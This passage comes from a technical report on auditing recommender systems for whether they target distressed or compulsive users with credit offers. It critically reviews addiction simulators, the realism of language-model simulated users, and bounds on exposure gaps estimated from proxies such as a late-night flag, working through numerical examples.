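If a and b are both 1 and w is 0, the user consumes one unit per session and the stock settles at 5. If w is 0.1, consumption rises to 2 and the stock to 10. With w at 0.2, neither ever settles. A small change in w can therefore separate a moderate user from a compulsive one. (Economists usually assume that the user also takes future sessions into account, which makes the calculation harder.)

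An auditor could make the simulated user's session length or time of day depend on the compulsion stock, let the recommender observe that signal, and plot the share of recommendations that are credit offers against the stock. If the share rises with the stock and falls again after a break, the recommender's policy responds to a temporary compulsive state.

### AddictSim

In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to logs from short-video apps and used it to train a simulator called AddictSim. One data set, THU, covers about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers. The other, KuaiRec, covers 1,411 Kuaishou users, almost all of whom had been shown all of the 3,327 videos in the data set.

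The logs contain no measure of utility, so Xu and colleagues constructed one by adding a model's estimate of the probability of a click to the share of the video the user watched. For each video they fitted

predicted click probability + share watched = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C is log₁₀(1 + seconds watched), and T is the stock from earlier videos in the session. A new session begins after a break of more than an hour.

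The average w was positive in both data sets, which the paper takes as evidence of addictive behaviour. The paper interprets a/b as the duration of the addictive phase, and reports 6.7 minutes for THU and 4.9 for KuaiRec. Advertising logs from the shopping site Taobao showed almost no such pattern. The value of w was close to zero for people who had watched fewer than 100 videos, highest for those who had watched 100 to 200, and moderate for those who had watched more than 300, who also had a longer duration.

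AddictSim is a language model that predicts from a user's recent videos how long they will watch the next one. In training, it makes several guesses at a time, and those with above-average rewards become more likely. The reward is the fitted utility, calculated first with the average a, b and w for all users, then with each user's own values. On THU, the average error in a session's total was 2.03, compared with 6.84 for the untrained model and 2.28 for the best alternative training method. The average error for a single video was 0.63. If that is on the same logarithmic scale as the model's output, a typical guess is wrong by a factor of about four.

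To test a remedy, the researchers reordered the videos in recorded sessions with two algorithms that balance exposure across categories, then used AddictSim to predict the new watch times. The duration fell from 6.7 to about 2.3 minutes, and w became negative. They conclude that variety can substantially reduce addictive behaviour and recommend such algorithms for teenagers.

### Whether a positive interaction term shows addiction

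Watch time appears on both sides of the regression. Someone who watches all of a one-minute video gets a higher utility score than someone who stops halfway, even if they regret watching it. A high score therefore shows that the user kept watching, but gives little evidence of whether they enjoyed it or could have stopped.

w can be positive even if earlier videos have no influence on later ones. Suppose some users are keen and others casual, and neither group is affected by what they have already watched. Keen users click more and watch longer. For any given watch time on the current video, a user with a large stock is more likely to be keen, and so has a higher predicted click probability. The regression has no separate term for the stock and no constant for each user, so this difference makes w positive. Fitting the model to each user separately would remove lasting differences between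 people, but w could still be positive because the same person can be keener on some evenings than others.

The stock is also very short-lived in the main results. Xu and colleagues set the decay to 0.9, so the stock loses 90% of its value with each video. If each video adds one unit, the stock runs 1, 1.1, 1.11, so it reflects little more than the previous video. (Their printed formula gives the most weight to the first video in the session, presumably by mistake.) Even if such a short memory influences viewing, the effect could just as easily come from interest in a topic as from a compulsion to watch.

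The durations are also hard to interpret. In the formula, a/b is the amount of watching at which utility from the current video peaks when the stock is zero, so it doesn't measure how long a session remains compulsive. The paper supports its figures with a finding that students watched videos for an average of 5.63 minutes, but that study was about video lectures.

The paper also claims that women, young people, rural users and people on low incomes are more prone to addiction. It reports that 49.3% of users with a positive w are men and 50.7% are women, and that 35.9% are young, 34.1% middle-aged and 30.0% old. Each set adds to 100%, so these can't be the rates of addiction within each group. If 40% of all users were young, 35.9% would mean that young people were less likely than average to have a positive w.

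An auditor could test the interaction term by shuffling the videos within each session, recalculating the stock and refitting the model. If w hardly changed, it would not be measuring an effect of earlier viewing on later viewing. A better measure of compulsion would exclude watch time and might instead use regret reported the next day or failed attempts to stop.

The simulated remedy has the same problems. Training rewarded AddictSim for following the fitted utility, and the researchers then used the same kind of regression to judge whether addiction had fallen. Users who found the reordered videos dull would also watch less, and the regression would score this as reduced addiction. The paper is inconsistent about variety because its results section associates similar videos with longer engagement, while its conclusion calls similarity a main cause of fatigue. The conclusion also suggests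 that platforms could use AddictSim to keep adult users coming back without burning them out, so it can also help companies exploit compulsion.

### Habit and planning

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model compulsion as a conflict between habit and planning. The simulated user has two estimates of how good each action is. The habit estimate comes from past rewards, and the planning estimate from an internal model of where each action leads. The user combines them as

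value = β × planning value + (1 − β) × habit value

Suppose scrolling has a habit value of 8 and a planning value of 2, while stopping has a habit value of 3 and a planning value of 6. With β = 0.5, scrolling scores 5 and stopping scores 4.5, so the user keeps scrolling. With β = 0.6, scrolling scores 4.4 and stopping scores 4.8, so the user stops.

The user moves between healthy and neutral states, brief and prolonged social media use, and unpleasant aftereffects. Each brief visit, for example, has a 50% chance of turning into prolonged use. Another group of states allows short visits with only limited penalties. The user's state changes during a run, but β stays fixed, so β represents a lasting trait. To study distress, an auditor could lower β for a few sessions at a time.

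The recommender is a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a few types of content and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. It gets +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. A basic bandit receives no information about the user's state, but it gives recent responses more weight, so its choices can still follow that state. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, the estimate for a type of content would fall from 1 to below zero after seven rejections in a row.

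Livella and colleagues simulated three types of user. The first (ADD) finds most content highly addictive, the second (NOSM) finds most content not addictive, and the third (NTRL) finds some content addictive and some not. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each combination of settings, divided each run into 200-step segments, and classified the user's behaviour in each segment as healthy, addicted, balanced or uncertain. "Addicted" here means choosing short-term rewards too often, and is not a diagnosis.

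With a recommender that only maximised engagement, most ADD users became addicted, while NOSM users gradually left the platform. Few users of any type settled into balanced use. A second module, PutOut, was rewarded when users avoided content and penalised for prolonged use. Adding it reduced addiction, but over time many users left altogether. The combination worked better when the engagement module, PutIn, learned more slowly. Letting each user response update both modules worked best, making balanced use more stable and substantially reducing addiction. This result held with 16 types of content as well as four.

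The paper describes these outcomes only in words, so readers can't tell how large the reductions were. It also measures how users behaved but doesn't report which content the recommender showed in each state. To find the exposure gap, an auditor would have to count the content shown in each state, which should be easy because the simulation already includes those states.

An earlier version of the model comes closer to examining the recommender's policy. In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) ran 900 simulations per setting and plotted the reward that the recommender expected from each of four types of content. The recommender correctly identified the type that users rewarded most, and could then steer them towards addictive behaviour. However, this version counted any user who did not follow the best possible policy as addicted, which would include someone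 who was merely slow to learn. Many more users became addicted when the researchers hid the healthy state from them.

### PsyBer-Agent

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, model mood more explicitly than the other two designs. A simulated user browses a website, with clicks and skips determined partly by three hidden states between 0 and 1:

- cognitive reserve, which rises with interest and falls with fatigue
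- emotional satisfaction
- self-congruence, or how well the items match the user's image of themselves

After each item, the states change according to

reserve ← reserve + 0.35 × (attractiveness − fatigue)

satisfaction ← 0.65 × satisfaction + 0.35 × satisfaction target

self-congruence ← 0.65 × self-congruence + 0.35 × congruence target

All results stay between 0 and 1. Attractiveness is the average of an item's novelty and its mismatch with the user's profile, on the theory that unfamiliar things arouse curiosity. Fatigue is the average of an item's complexity and its similarity to recent items. The satisfaction target is the average of fit, novelty × fit, and popularity. The congruence target is fit minus "self-conflict", which measures how much more the item resembles the user's recent consumption than their long-term preferences.

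Suppose the reserve, satisfaction and self-congruence are all at 0.7, and a user who has been looking at sofas sees another one. Its fit is 0.8, so the mismatch is 0.2. Novelty is 0.1, complexity 0.4, similarity to recent items 0.8 and popularity 0.6. Attractiveness is then 0.15 and fatigue 0.6, so the reserve falls to 0.7 + 0.35 × (0.15 − 0.6) = 0.54. The satisfaction target is (0.8 + 0.08 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.49, which lowers satisfaction to 0.63. If the sofa's similarity to recent purchases is 0.9 and its similarity to long-term preferences is 0.6, the conflict is 0.3 and self-congruence also falls to 0.63.

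The conflict measure rises when someone's recent behaviour departs from their usual tastes, so it could help detect a fortnight of compulsive behaviour. But it would miss a person who has gambled compulsively for years, because gambling would already dominate the long-term preferences that the model treats as their ideal self.

#### Calibration to logs

Logs don't record these states, so Zhang and colleagues run each real user's clicks through the update rules to obtain a reference sequence of states. They then match steps of a simulated session to the most similar steps of the real one, using a method that allows the sessions to differ in length and some steps to remain unmatched. The matches provide target probabilities for clicking each item or skipping the page, and a small model learns to reproduce those probabilities. A language model takes over in the roughly 0.6% of cases where the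 small model can't make a reliable choice.

This procedure calibrates the clicks but leaves the rules for the states unchanged. If real users become distressed in a way those rules don't describe, the simulated states and the reference states will both be wrong in the same way. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that the same clicks can fit more than one psychological history. Their measure of error in the states fell from 0.165 for a simple prompted model to 0.064 for the full system, but that shows only that the simulator is consistent with its own rules.

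#### Benchmark results

In a test on film data with 500 users and ten decisions each, PsyBer-Agent chose the same action as the real user only 27.5% of the time. The best of four other simulators managed 25.4%, and guessing at random among the four items on each page and the option to skip would be right about 20% of the time. In a separate comparison, removing the three-state engine reduced accuracy from 28.0% to 24.5%, so the states seem to help a little.

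Another experiment compared 500 simulated users with 500 real ones on the same website. The real users clicked 30.0% of the time and the simulated ones 29.6%, a gap of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 40.6 points in the film test. The tests used different procedures, but the paper doesn't explain why the gaps differ so much. The two ranking scores listed for the real users, 0.2380 and 0.1166, are identical to one recommender's offline scores on magazine data, so they may describe the recommender rather than the people. An auditor shouldn't rely on this experiment without seeing the underlying data.

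The simulator also becomes less accurate in longer sessions. Its main score is 19% lower after 50 steps than in a short run, and 55% lower after 100. This is a serious weakness for auditing compulsive use, where long sessions matter most.

### What each design can reveal about a policy

| Design | Temporary hidden state | What an auditor could learn with it | What its creators used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
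| AddictSim | Stock of recent viewing | Whether offers change as use builds up and after a break | Modelling compulsive viewing and testing a remedy |
| Dual-system model | Healthy, brief use, prolonged use, aftereffects | Whether an objective leads to compulsive use, and in which users | Testing a recommender designed to reduce addiction |
| PsyBer-Agent | Reserve, satisfaction, self-congruence | Whether a working recommender's offers follow fatigue or low satisfaction | Testing recommenders before release |

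None of these simulators was built to audit a deployed system. The dual-system model is the least suited to this, because its content consists of a few abstract types that a real shop's recommender could not process. It is more useful for evaluating an objective before anyone builds the recommender. For example, a regulator could use it to test whether rewarding a recommender for accepted offers leads to compulsive use even when no one intends it.

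AddictSim works with real videos, but in the published experiment the researchers fixed the order of the videos before predicting how long users would watch them, so the recommender could not use those watch times to respond to the user's state. An auditor would need to feed each predicted watch time back to the recommender before it chose the next video, and add a rule for whether the simulated user accepts or refuses an offer.

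PsyBer-Agent needs the least adaptation. Its website already works with seven types of recommender, which take the simulated user's clicks and return new items. An auditor could add a copy of the deployed recommender and compare the offers it makes when the simulated user's satisfaction is high and when it is low. At the reported cost of about $4.45 per thousand simulated sessions, even a large test would be affordable. But a low satisfaction score means recent items suited the user badly, which is different from being sad or lonely.

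All three designs also leave out causes of distress outside the service. Their simulated users' states change only through what they see and do on the service, whereas a real user may open the app after losing a job. The auditor could add such events by making distress begin at random in, say, 5% of sessions. This would work like a randomised experiment, because the episodes would be independent of the user's traits and history. The auditor could compare the offers these users receive in later sessions with those made to otherwise identical users who had no episode, and add a placebo group, as with simulated accounts. A difference would show that the recommender responds to distress as the auditor has modelled it. Whether it would treat real people the same way depends on how closely the signals leaked by the simulated users resemble those leaked by real people.

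## How far simulator findings carry over to real users

A simulated audit of the shopping app can establish that the recommender would show distressed users more credit offers if they behaved like the simulated ones. Establishing that it does show real distressed users more credit offers also requires evidence about real people.

### The evidence each claim needs

Suppose the offer depends on a user's state only through the flag for long late-night sessions. The exposure gap is then

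gap = [P(credit | flag) − P(credit | no flag)] × [P(flag | distressed) − P(flag | calm)]

The first bracket describes the recommender, and an auditor can measure it by running a copy against simulated users, however crude they are. The second describes people, and in a simulation the designer sets it. In the log used earlier, the app showed credit in 80% of flagged sessions and 30% of the others, so the first bracket is 50 points. Three designers might all assume that 20% of sessions belong to distressed users, but disagree about when those users shop:

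| Designer's assumption | Distressed sessions with the flag | Calm sessions with the flag | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress keeps people up shopping | 60% | 10% | 25 points |
| Distress hardly affects shopping hours | 28% | 18% | 5 points |
| Distressed people shop less at night | 8% | 23% | −7.5 points |

The recommender is the same in all three rows. To support the first claim, the auditor needs a copy of the deployed recommender and a full description of the simulated users. To support the second, the auditor also has to find out how often the flag appears when real users are distressed and when they are calm.

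### What unrealistic users can reveal

Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, argue that simple test users designed for the purpose can reveal the range of things a recommender might do, even if they aren't realistic. They consider modelling users realistically at least as hard as building a good recommender. In their example, even if only a few people are prone to skipping meals for dessert, it is worth knowing whether a food recommender would encourage them.

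One study's simplest test users pick at random from the recommended items, so their preferences cannot explain any trend in what they consume. On a large production recommender, each user started from one random item, on average at about the 50th percentile of popularity. The next item they consumed averaged about 34 percentile points higher. After that, popularity drifted slightly down on average, but it rose in 41% of the runs.

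The argument only partly carries over to emotional states. A simulated user who always picks popular items has a preference for popular items, because its choices define that preference. Searching for loans at 2 a.m. does not define distress in the same way, so the auditor still needs evidence that distressed people do this, as with scripted accounts on live platforms.

A null result is weak evidence here too. In the production test, Yao and colleagues used standard values for inputs other than the chosen items, such as timing. Simulated users built that way could not show whether a recommender responds to the time of day.

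### The circularity objection

An audit that uses simulated users may find only what the designer built in, because the designer decides what distress looks like. This objection is close to decisive if the recommender learned from those users. A designer who makes distressed users four times as likely to accept credit, and gives them a signal the recommender can detect, has largely determined what a recommender that maximises conversions will learn.

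The objection is weaker when the audit tests a copy of the deployed recommender. The copy learned from real sessions and might not have responded to the simulated signals, so its response to them is a real finding. However, the designer still chose the signals and labeled them as distress.

Having a language model play the distressed user does not solve this, because it replaces the designer's idea of distress with whatever the model learned from its training text. It also adds a problem that Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call user drift. They gave pairs of simulated users the same age and sex, then exposed the two users in each pair to different conditions, such as an assistant that praised a film and one that disparaged it. Afterwards they asked both users about traits the conditions could not have changed in a real person, such as race and citizenship.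 Across several families of models, the answers differed between the conditions, because the models had filled in unspecified details about the user to suit the conversation.

An auditor who asks a model to play the same user calm and then distressed may therefore get a poorer user the second time. The recommender's response to poverty would then look like a response to distress. To check for this, the auditor can ask both versions about facts that one bad evening can't change, such as income band, and calculate

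distance = ½ × Σ_z |P(z | distressed) − P(z | calm)|

where z runs over the possible answers. If 30% of the calm versions and 50% of the distressed ones report a low income, and the rest do not, the distance is 0.2. Chance alone keeps it above zero, so the auditor should compare it with the distance between two batches of calm runs. Lin and colleagues often reduced the drift by adding details relevant to the experiment to the user's description, while general demographic details sometimes made it worse. For credit offers, the auditor should probably specify income, debts and past purchases.

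### Matching held-out logs

The most basic check is to compare simulated sessions with real ones that the designer did not use to build the simulator. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) lists measures such as session statistics, click decisions and the time spent on a page. But all three simulators in the table would pass this check against the shopping app's totals, because each produces the flag in 20% of sessions and credit offers in 40%. Comparison with logs can rule out a simulator, but without a record of users' states it can't show which of the remaining ones is right.

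Language-model simulators often fail even this check. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 of them on coding and writing tasks from real conversations with AI assistants. The researchers sorted conversations into 500 clusters of similar user behaviour and measured how much the distribution across clusters differed between real and simulated users, with 0 meaning identical. Two groups of real users compared with each other scored 0.03 for coding and 0.02 for writing. The best simulators scored 0.25 for coding and 0.41 for writing, and the one that scored 0.41 had an advantage because its training data overlapped with the test data.

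A simulator that is accurate on average can also be wrong about particular groups. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, a language model read the real exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). In a sample of 374 conversations, the simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than the real ones for customers who went on to buy and 0.40 higher for those who did not. Among the non-buyers, 25% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones.

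Chen then told the simulator that customers may be uninterested or impatient. This cut the average error from 0.24 to −0.04 but barely changed the difference between the two groups (0.30 before, 0.29 after). Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to imitate uninterested customers but not to predict which customers would be uninterested.

This criticism is partly unfair, because the simulator's replies are based only on the conversation, while real customers also know what they intend to do. If half the customers at some point in a conversation are about to refuse and half are about to ask the price, a perfect simulator would produce each message half the time. Its messages would look too keen for the non-buyers and not keen enough for the buyers. The instructed simulator showed this pattern (+0.10 and −0.19). The original simulator's excessive enthusiasm is harder to explain this way,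 though that result comes from one service and no person checked the labels.

### Matching responses to interventions

An audit uses the simulator to predict what would happen if the offer policy changed, so simulated users also have to respond to different offers as real users do. Suppose two simulators both reproduce the 25% rate of missed payments in flagged sessions, where 80% of offers are credit. In one, 30% of users miss a payment after a credit offer and 5% after a discount. In the other, 25% miss one after either offer. For the state-blind policy, which shows credit 30% of the time, the first predicts a rate of 12.5% and the second 25%. The auditor can find out which is closer by comparing both simulators with a sample of real sessions in which offers were randomised.

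In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) built a data set for this kind of check from 4,146 shopping conversations by 897 paid participants. About a fifth of the conversations were with a deliberately unhelpful assistant. Participants' average frustration scores were 0.16 with the unhelpful assistant and 0.06 with the good one, and their average satisfaction scores were 0.23 and 0.38 respectively. A simulator based on conversations with the good assistant should show a similar change when tested with the unhelpful one. All three simulators they tested were noticeably unrealistic, but the two that used real conversations adapted better to the unhelpful assistant than the one that had only written instructions.

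Simulated participants can also show effects that people do not. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. An audit with similar errors would report many effects of distress on behaviour that real users do not show.

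Simulators sometimes get even the direction of an effect wrong. Real users tend to disclose more when they have explicit control over their data, but *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that some simulated users did the opposite. A single correction factor is also unlikely to work, because the direction of the error can vary with task difficulty. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users understated how often AI agents succeed with real users on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderate ones.

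Hullman and colleagues prefer to correct a large simulated sample with a small human one. In the simplest case,

corrected effect = simulated effect in the large sample + (human effect − simulated effect) in the small sample

Suppose the simulated effect is 12 points in a large sample and 9 in a small one, and the effect measured in real people in the small sample is 4. The simulator overestimates the effect by 5 points in the small sample, so the corrected effect is 12 − 5 = 7 points. If the small sample is representative, a poor simulator makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it. To correct the estimated effect of distress, however, the auditor needs people whose distress is known.

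*Mirroring Users* (2025) reports that fine-tuning simulators on feedback from recommender systems brought them significantly closer to real users' preferences. But feedback without any record of mood can't directly train a simulator to reproduce how preferences change with mood.

### Repeating the audit over many simulators

Because the logs are consistent with several simulators, the auditor should run the audit with all of them and report the range of results, which is −7.5 to 25 points in the example. The simulators should vary in how strong the signals are, which signals distress produces, and how long an episode lasts.

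If the gap is positive in 90 out of 100 simulators, that doesn't mean there is a 90% chance of targeting, because the designer chose the 100. Reporting the assumption that the result depends on is more useful. Here the gap is positive only if distressed people shop late more often than calm people, and researchers can investigate separately whether they do. Mehri and colleagues found that most of their simulators behaved alike, so swapping one language model for another adds less variety than it seems to. Combining two simulators that behaved differently brought the mix closer to real users than either was alone.

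A simulator can be less realistic when it is used to compare two versions of a recommender because, as Balog and Zhai point out, it only has to put them in the right order. In the example, the version that responds more strongly to the flag has the larger gap whenever the flag is assumed to be more common when users are distressed.

### Planting recommenders with known behaviour

An auditor can measure the audit's own error rates by building recommenders whose behaviour is known, auditing each without knowing which it is, and counting the mistakes. With 100 recommenders of each kind, the (invented) results might be:

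| Planted recommender | Audits that report targeting |
|---|---|
| Ignores the user's state and everything related to it | 4 |
| Responds only to a chronically low bank balance | 19 |
| Responds to late-night sessions, with a gap of 5 points | 38 |
| Responds to late-night sessions, with a gap of 25 points | 97 |
| Responds to typing speed, which the simulated users lack | 5 |

This audit rarely flags a recommender that ignores everything related to distress, but in 19% of cases it misclassifies a response to a trait as a response to a state. It misses 62% of the weak targeting and is useless for detecting targeting by typing speed. The typing-speed row would not exist if the simulator's designer had also chosen the planted policies, so someone else should choose them. Small tests can also be too reassuring, because even with no false alarms in 100 audits, the true false-alarm rate could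 be as high as 3%.

Planted recommenders should resemble the suspected one. A rule that shows credit offers whenever the simulated user is distressed would be too easy to catch. A better method is to alter the training log so that credit offers convert well in late-night sessions, then retrain the recommender so that it learns the pattern from the data.

Balog and Zhai describe a related method for testing simulators. A "tester" is a pair of systems, one of which researchers expect to perform better under some condition, and a simulator passes if its results match that expectation. They add that the testers may be unreliable. This method evaluates the simulator but does not measure how often an audit misses cases or raises false alarms, and there may be no published planted-policy test for emotional targeting. Error rates from such a test would apply only to simulated users, because planting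 a policy that exploits distress on a live service would harm real people.

### Heavy, compulsive and distressed users

The closest evidence on compulsive use comes from *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which examined two language-model simulators. Each simulated user has tastes and an "activity" level, which is supposed to affect only how long the user browses. The users saw lists of 20 films or CDs, four to a page, with the best matches first.

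In one of the simulators, raising users' activity from low to high increased the average number of film pages viewed from 1.0 to 3.1 and the satisfaction score from 3.2 to 7.4. When the researchers filled the lists with nine poor matches for every good one, the same change still raised satisfaction from 3.1 to 6.5. But among real users, more active ones give lower ratings on average (a rank correlation of −0.37 for films and −0.07 for CDs). Kim and colleagues take this to mean that heavy users are stricter, though people who have rated hundreds of films may also have few favourites left to rate.

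An auditor who simulated compulsive use by raising the activity level would get a simulated user who accepts poor recommendations and reports being satisfied with them. The audit could then wrongly suggest that heavy users benefit. Kim and colleagues address this by giving the simulator information on how well each page fits the user's usual tastes, and by making it leave after two poor pages in a row. That is reasonable for ordinary browsing, but it would defeat the purpose of an audit of compulsive use, which has to allow for people who can't stop.

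None of these studies compared simulated users with people known to be distressed or using a service compulsively, and high activity alone does not establish compulsion. Participants in Meshi and colleagues' study reported frustration, but a bad shopping assistant had caused it during a paid task. *Autonomous Information Seeking* lists calibrating user simulators among the field's unresolved problems.

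An auditor could first validate a simulator with volunteers who report their mood every week, as in the probing example. The auditor would build the simulator from half of the volunteers' data, then test whether it predicts how the other half's shopping hours, searches and acceptance of offers change between calm and distressed weeks.

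## What can be concluded when the state is never labelled

Most auditors will have a log and a proxy for mood, such as the shopping app's late-night flag, but few will have volunteers who report their moods. The 50-point gap was calculated from that log by counting every flagged session as distressed and every unflagged one as calm. Suppose a small survey finds that 40% of flagged sessions and 10% of unflagged ones belong to distressed users.

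### Three answers from one log

The 1,000 flagged sessions then include 400 distressed ones, and so do the 4,000 unflagged sessions. That makes 800 distressed sessions and 4,200 calm ones. The app made 2,000 credit offers in total, so if distressed users saw D of them, the true exposure gap is

gap = D / 800 − (2,000 − D) / 4,200

The log doesn't record which sessions were distressed, so an auditor can't calculate D from it alone. If the offer depends on distress only through the flag, distressed users see credit as often as anyone else with the same flag. D is then 0.8 × 400 + 0.3 × 400 = 440, and the gap is about 18 points.

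Without that assumption, D could be as high as 800, because there were enough credit offers in both groups for every distressed user to see one. It can't be lower than 200. The app showed only 200 discounts in flagged sessions, so at least 200 of the 400 distressed users there saw credit. Unflagged sessions don't raise this minimum, because they had enough discounts for every distressed user in them.

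| What the recommender does | Distressed users who see credit | Calm users who see credit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows credit to every distressed user | 100% | 29% | +71 points |
| Responds to distress only through the flag | 55% | 37% | +18 points |
| Gives distressed users discounts whenever it can | 25% | 43% | −18 points |

In the top row, the recommender might have found a signal that identifies distress perfectly, such as typing speed. In the bottom row, the company might have built a safeguard that reserves discounts for distressed users. Both systems would produce the same log, with 800 credit offers in flagged sessions and 1,200 in the rest. Collecting more sessions of the same kind would not help the auditor tell them apart.

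### How informative the proxies have to be

This is a case of partial identification, in which the data determine only a range for a quantity. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) work out the general solution in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Their main example is American lenders, who generally may not ask applicants their race. They assume the auditor has two data sets that cannot be joined, one with decisions and proxies and the other with proxies and group membership. For the shop, the log would be the first data set and the survey the second.

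For each value of the proxies, let p be the share of sessions that are distressed and c the share with a credit offer. The share that are both lies between

max(0, p + c − 1) and min(p, c)

This gives 20% to 40% of flagged sessions, or 200 to 400, and 0% to 10% of unflagged sessions, or up to 400. Adding these up gives the same limits for D as before. Kallus and colleagues prove that the range is as narrow as the two data sets allow. It shrinks to a single value only if the proxies almost always determine either the group or the decision. Otherwise, they consider any single estimate "fundamentally spurious" unless the auditor adds a further assumption.

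The flag narrows the range, which would be −48 to +71 points without any proxy. With a better proxy, an auditor could establish that the gap is positive. Suppose 900 sessions include a search about debt, and 720 of these are distressed, compared with only 80 of the other 4,100. If the app showed credit in 600 of the 900 sessions and 1,400 of the rest, D would be between 420 and 680, and the gap would be between 15 and 54 points.

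In Kallus and colleagues' examples, location and income were such weak proxies for race that the ranges for mortgage decisions were wide. Adding a mild smoothness assumption only slightly narrowed the range obtained using income. In a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the ranges were narrow because genetic data predicted race well.

Proxies for mood are likely to be closer to the mortgage case. HealthDay's *150+ Minutes of Social Media Daily Tied to Depression in Adults* (2026) describes models built to identify self-reported depression among 183,000 survey respondents. Depending on the year, the models scored a random respondent who reported depression above a random one who didn't 65% to 73% of the time. A flag that marked 65% of distressed sessions and 35% of calm ones would perform about as well as the weakest of these models. It would leave the shop's range at −48 to +71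 unless credit offers were very common or very rare in one of the two groups.

### Why a proxy can exaggerate the gap

Regulators have relied on single estimates in major cases. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated car buyers' race from their surnames and addresses, and used the results in a case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million. The method was controversial, partly because studies of mortgage data had found that it overstated racial disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain why this can happen in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

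In one of their examples, a lender accepts all 100 applicants from a rich neighbourhood and none of the 100 from a poor one. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, so the lender accepts 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would find a gap of 100 points. Using neighbourhood as a proxy for group exaggerates the gap because neighbourhood also predicts the lender's decision.

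The late-night flag does the same. Half of the distressed sessions are unflagged, so the auditor counts them as calm, and users in those sessions see credit offers only 30% of the time. The auditor also counts 600 calm sessions with many credit offers as distressed. If the recommender responds to distress only through the flag, the 50-point gap in credit offers between flagged and unflagged sessions is nearly three times the true gap between distressed and calm sessions.

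Chen and colleagues analyse a rule that assigns a person to a group only if the probability of membership exceeds a threshold of at least 50%. The rule would label none of the shop's sessions as distressed, because the probability of distress is only 40% even in flagged sessions. This will often happen when a state is rare.

They propose weighting each case by its probability instead. A flagged session then counts as 0.4 of a distressed session and 0.6 of a calm one, and an unflagged session as 0.1 and 0.9. This gives the 18-point estimate. They show that in a large sample, the error in a group's estimated rate is

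error = −(average covariance between group membership and the decision, at equal values of the proxies) / (group's share of the population)

Suppose the recommender also uses typing speed, and that in flagged sessions it shows credit to 90% of distressed users and 73% of calm users. In unflagged sessions, it shows credit to 50% of distressed users and 28% of calm users. These rates are consistent with the log. The average covariance between distress and seeing credit within the two types of session is 0.024, and 16% of users are distressed, so the estimated share of distressed users who see credit is 0.024 / 0.16 = 15 points too low. The true gap between distressed and calm users is 36 points, but the weighted estimate is still 18 points.

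Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicant's race, using neighbourhood as the only proxy for race. Assigning people by threshold generally overstated the disparities, and weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%.

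Weighting therefore tends to miss targeting that works through inputs the auditor doesn't have. If the auditor assumes that, at equal values of the flag, distressed users are at least as likely as calm ones to be shown credit offers, the range becomes 18 to 71 points. The auditor would need evidence for this assumption, because it rules out that the company is protecting distressed users.

### When the auditor holds every input

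A recommender can react to distress only through its inputs. If two sessions have identical inputs, the recommender gives the credit offer the same probability in both, even if one user is distressed and the other is calm. Any difference in whether they see the offer comes from a random draw unrelated to how they feel. Chen and colleagues note that the weighted estimate is therefore correct in large samples when the proxies include everything the recommender uses.

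An auditor who holds every input needs only a sample that links those inputs to users' true states. With π(credit | x) for the probability that the policy shows credit given inputs x,

gap = average π(credit | x) in distressed sessions − average π(credit | x) in calm sessions

If the flag were the recommender's only input, the average would be 55% for distressed sessions and 37% for calm ones, and the 18-point gap would be exact. Real recommenders have hundreds of inputs, and no two sessions may be alike, but the auditor doesn't need to match sessions. If the log records the probability of credit in every session, that column is enough, as in the night-purchase example. Otherwise, the auditor can run a copy of the recommender on the inputs from the labelled sessions.

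The sample can be fairly small. With labels for 300 distressed and 300 calm sessions, all independent, an auditor could estimate the 18-point gap to within about 3.5 points by averaging the logged probabilities. If the log recorded only the offers, counting them would give an estimate accurate to within about 8 points. Either estimate is far more informative than the range of −18 to +71 points that would remain even with millions of unlabelled sessions.

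An auditor can reuse a labelled sample if it includes complete inputs. When the company updates its model, the auditor can run the new version on the stored inputs without asking anyone about their mood again. This stops working if people's behaviour changes so much that the stored inputs no longer resemble those of current distressed users.

"Every input" includes the user embedding, anything used in candidate selection, and the advertisers' own targeting. If one of these is missing, the auditor can again only give a range, though a narrow one if the remaining inputs predict the offer well. The argument also covers only what the recommender chooses. If distressed users scroll further and see more of the offers on a page, the policy's probabilities won't reflect that.

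The gap could still come from a lasting trait, such as a chronically low bank balance, so the auditor should also compare each volunteer's distressed sessions with their calm ones.

### Inferring the state from several proxies

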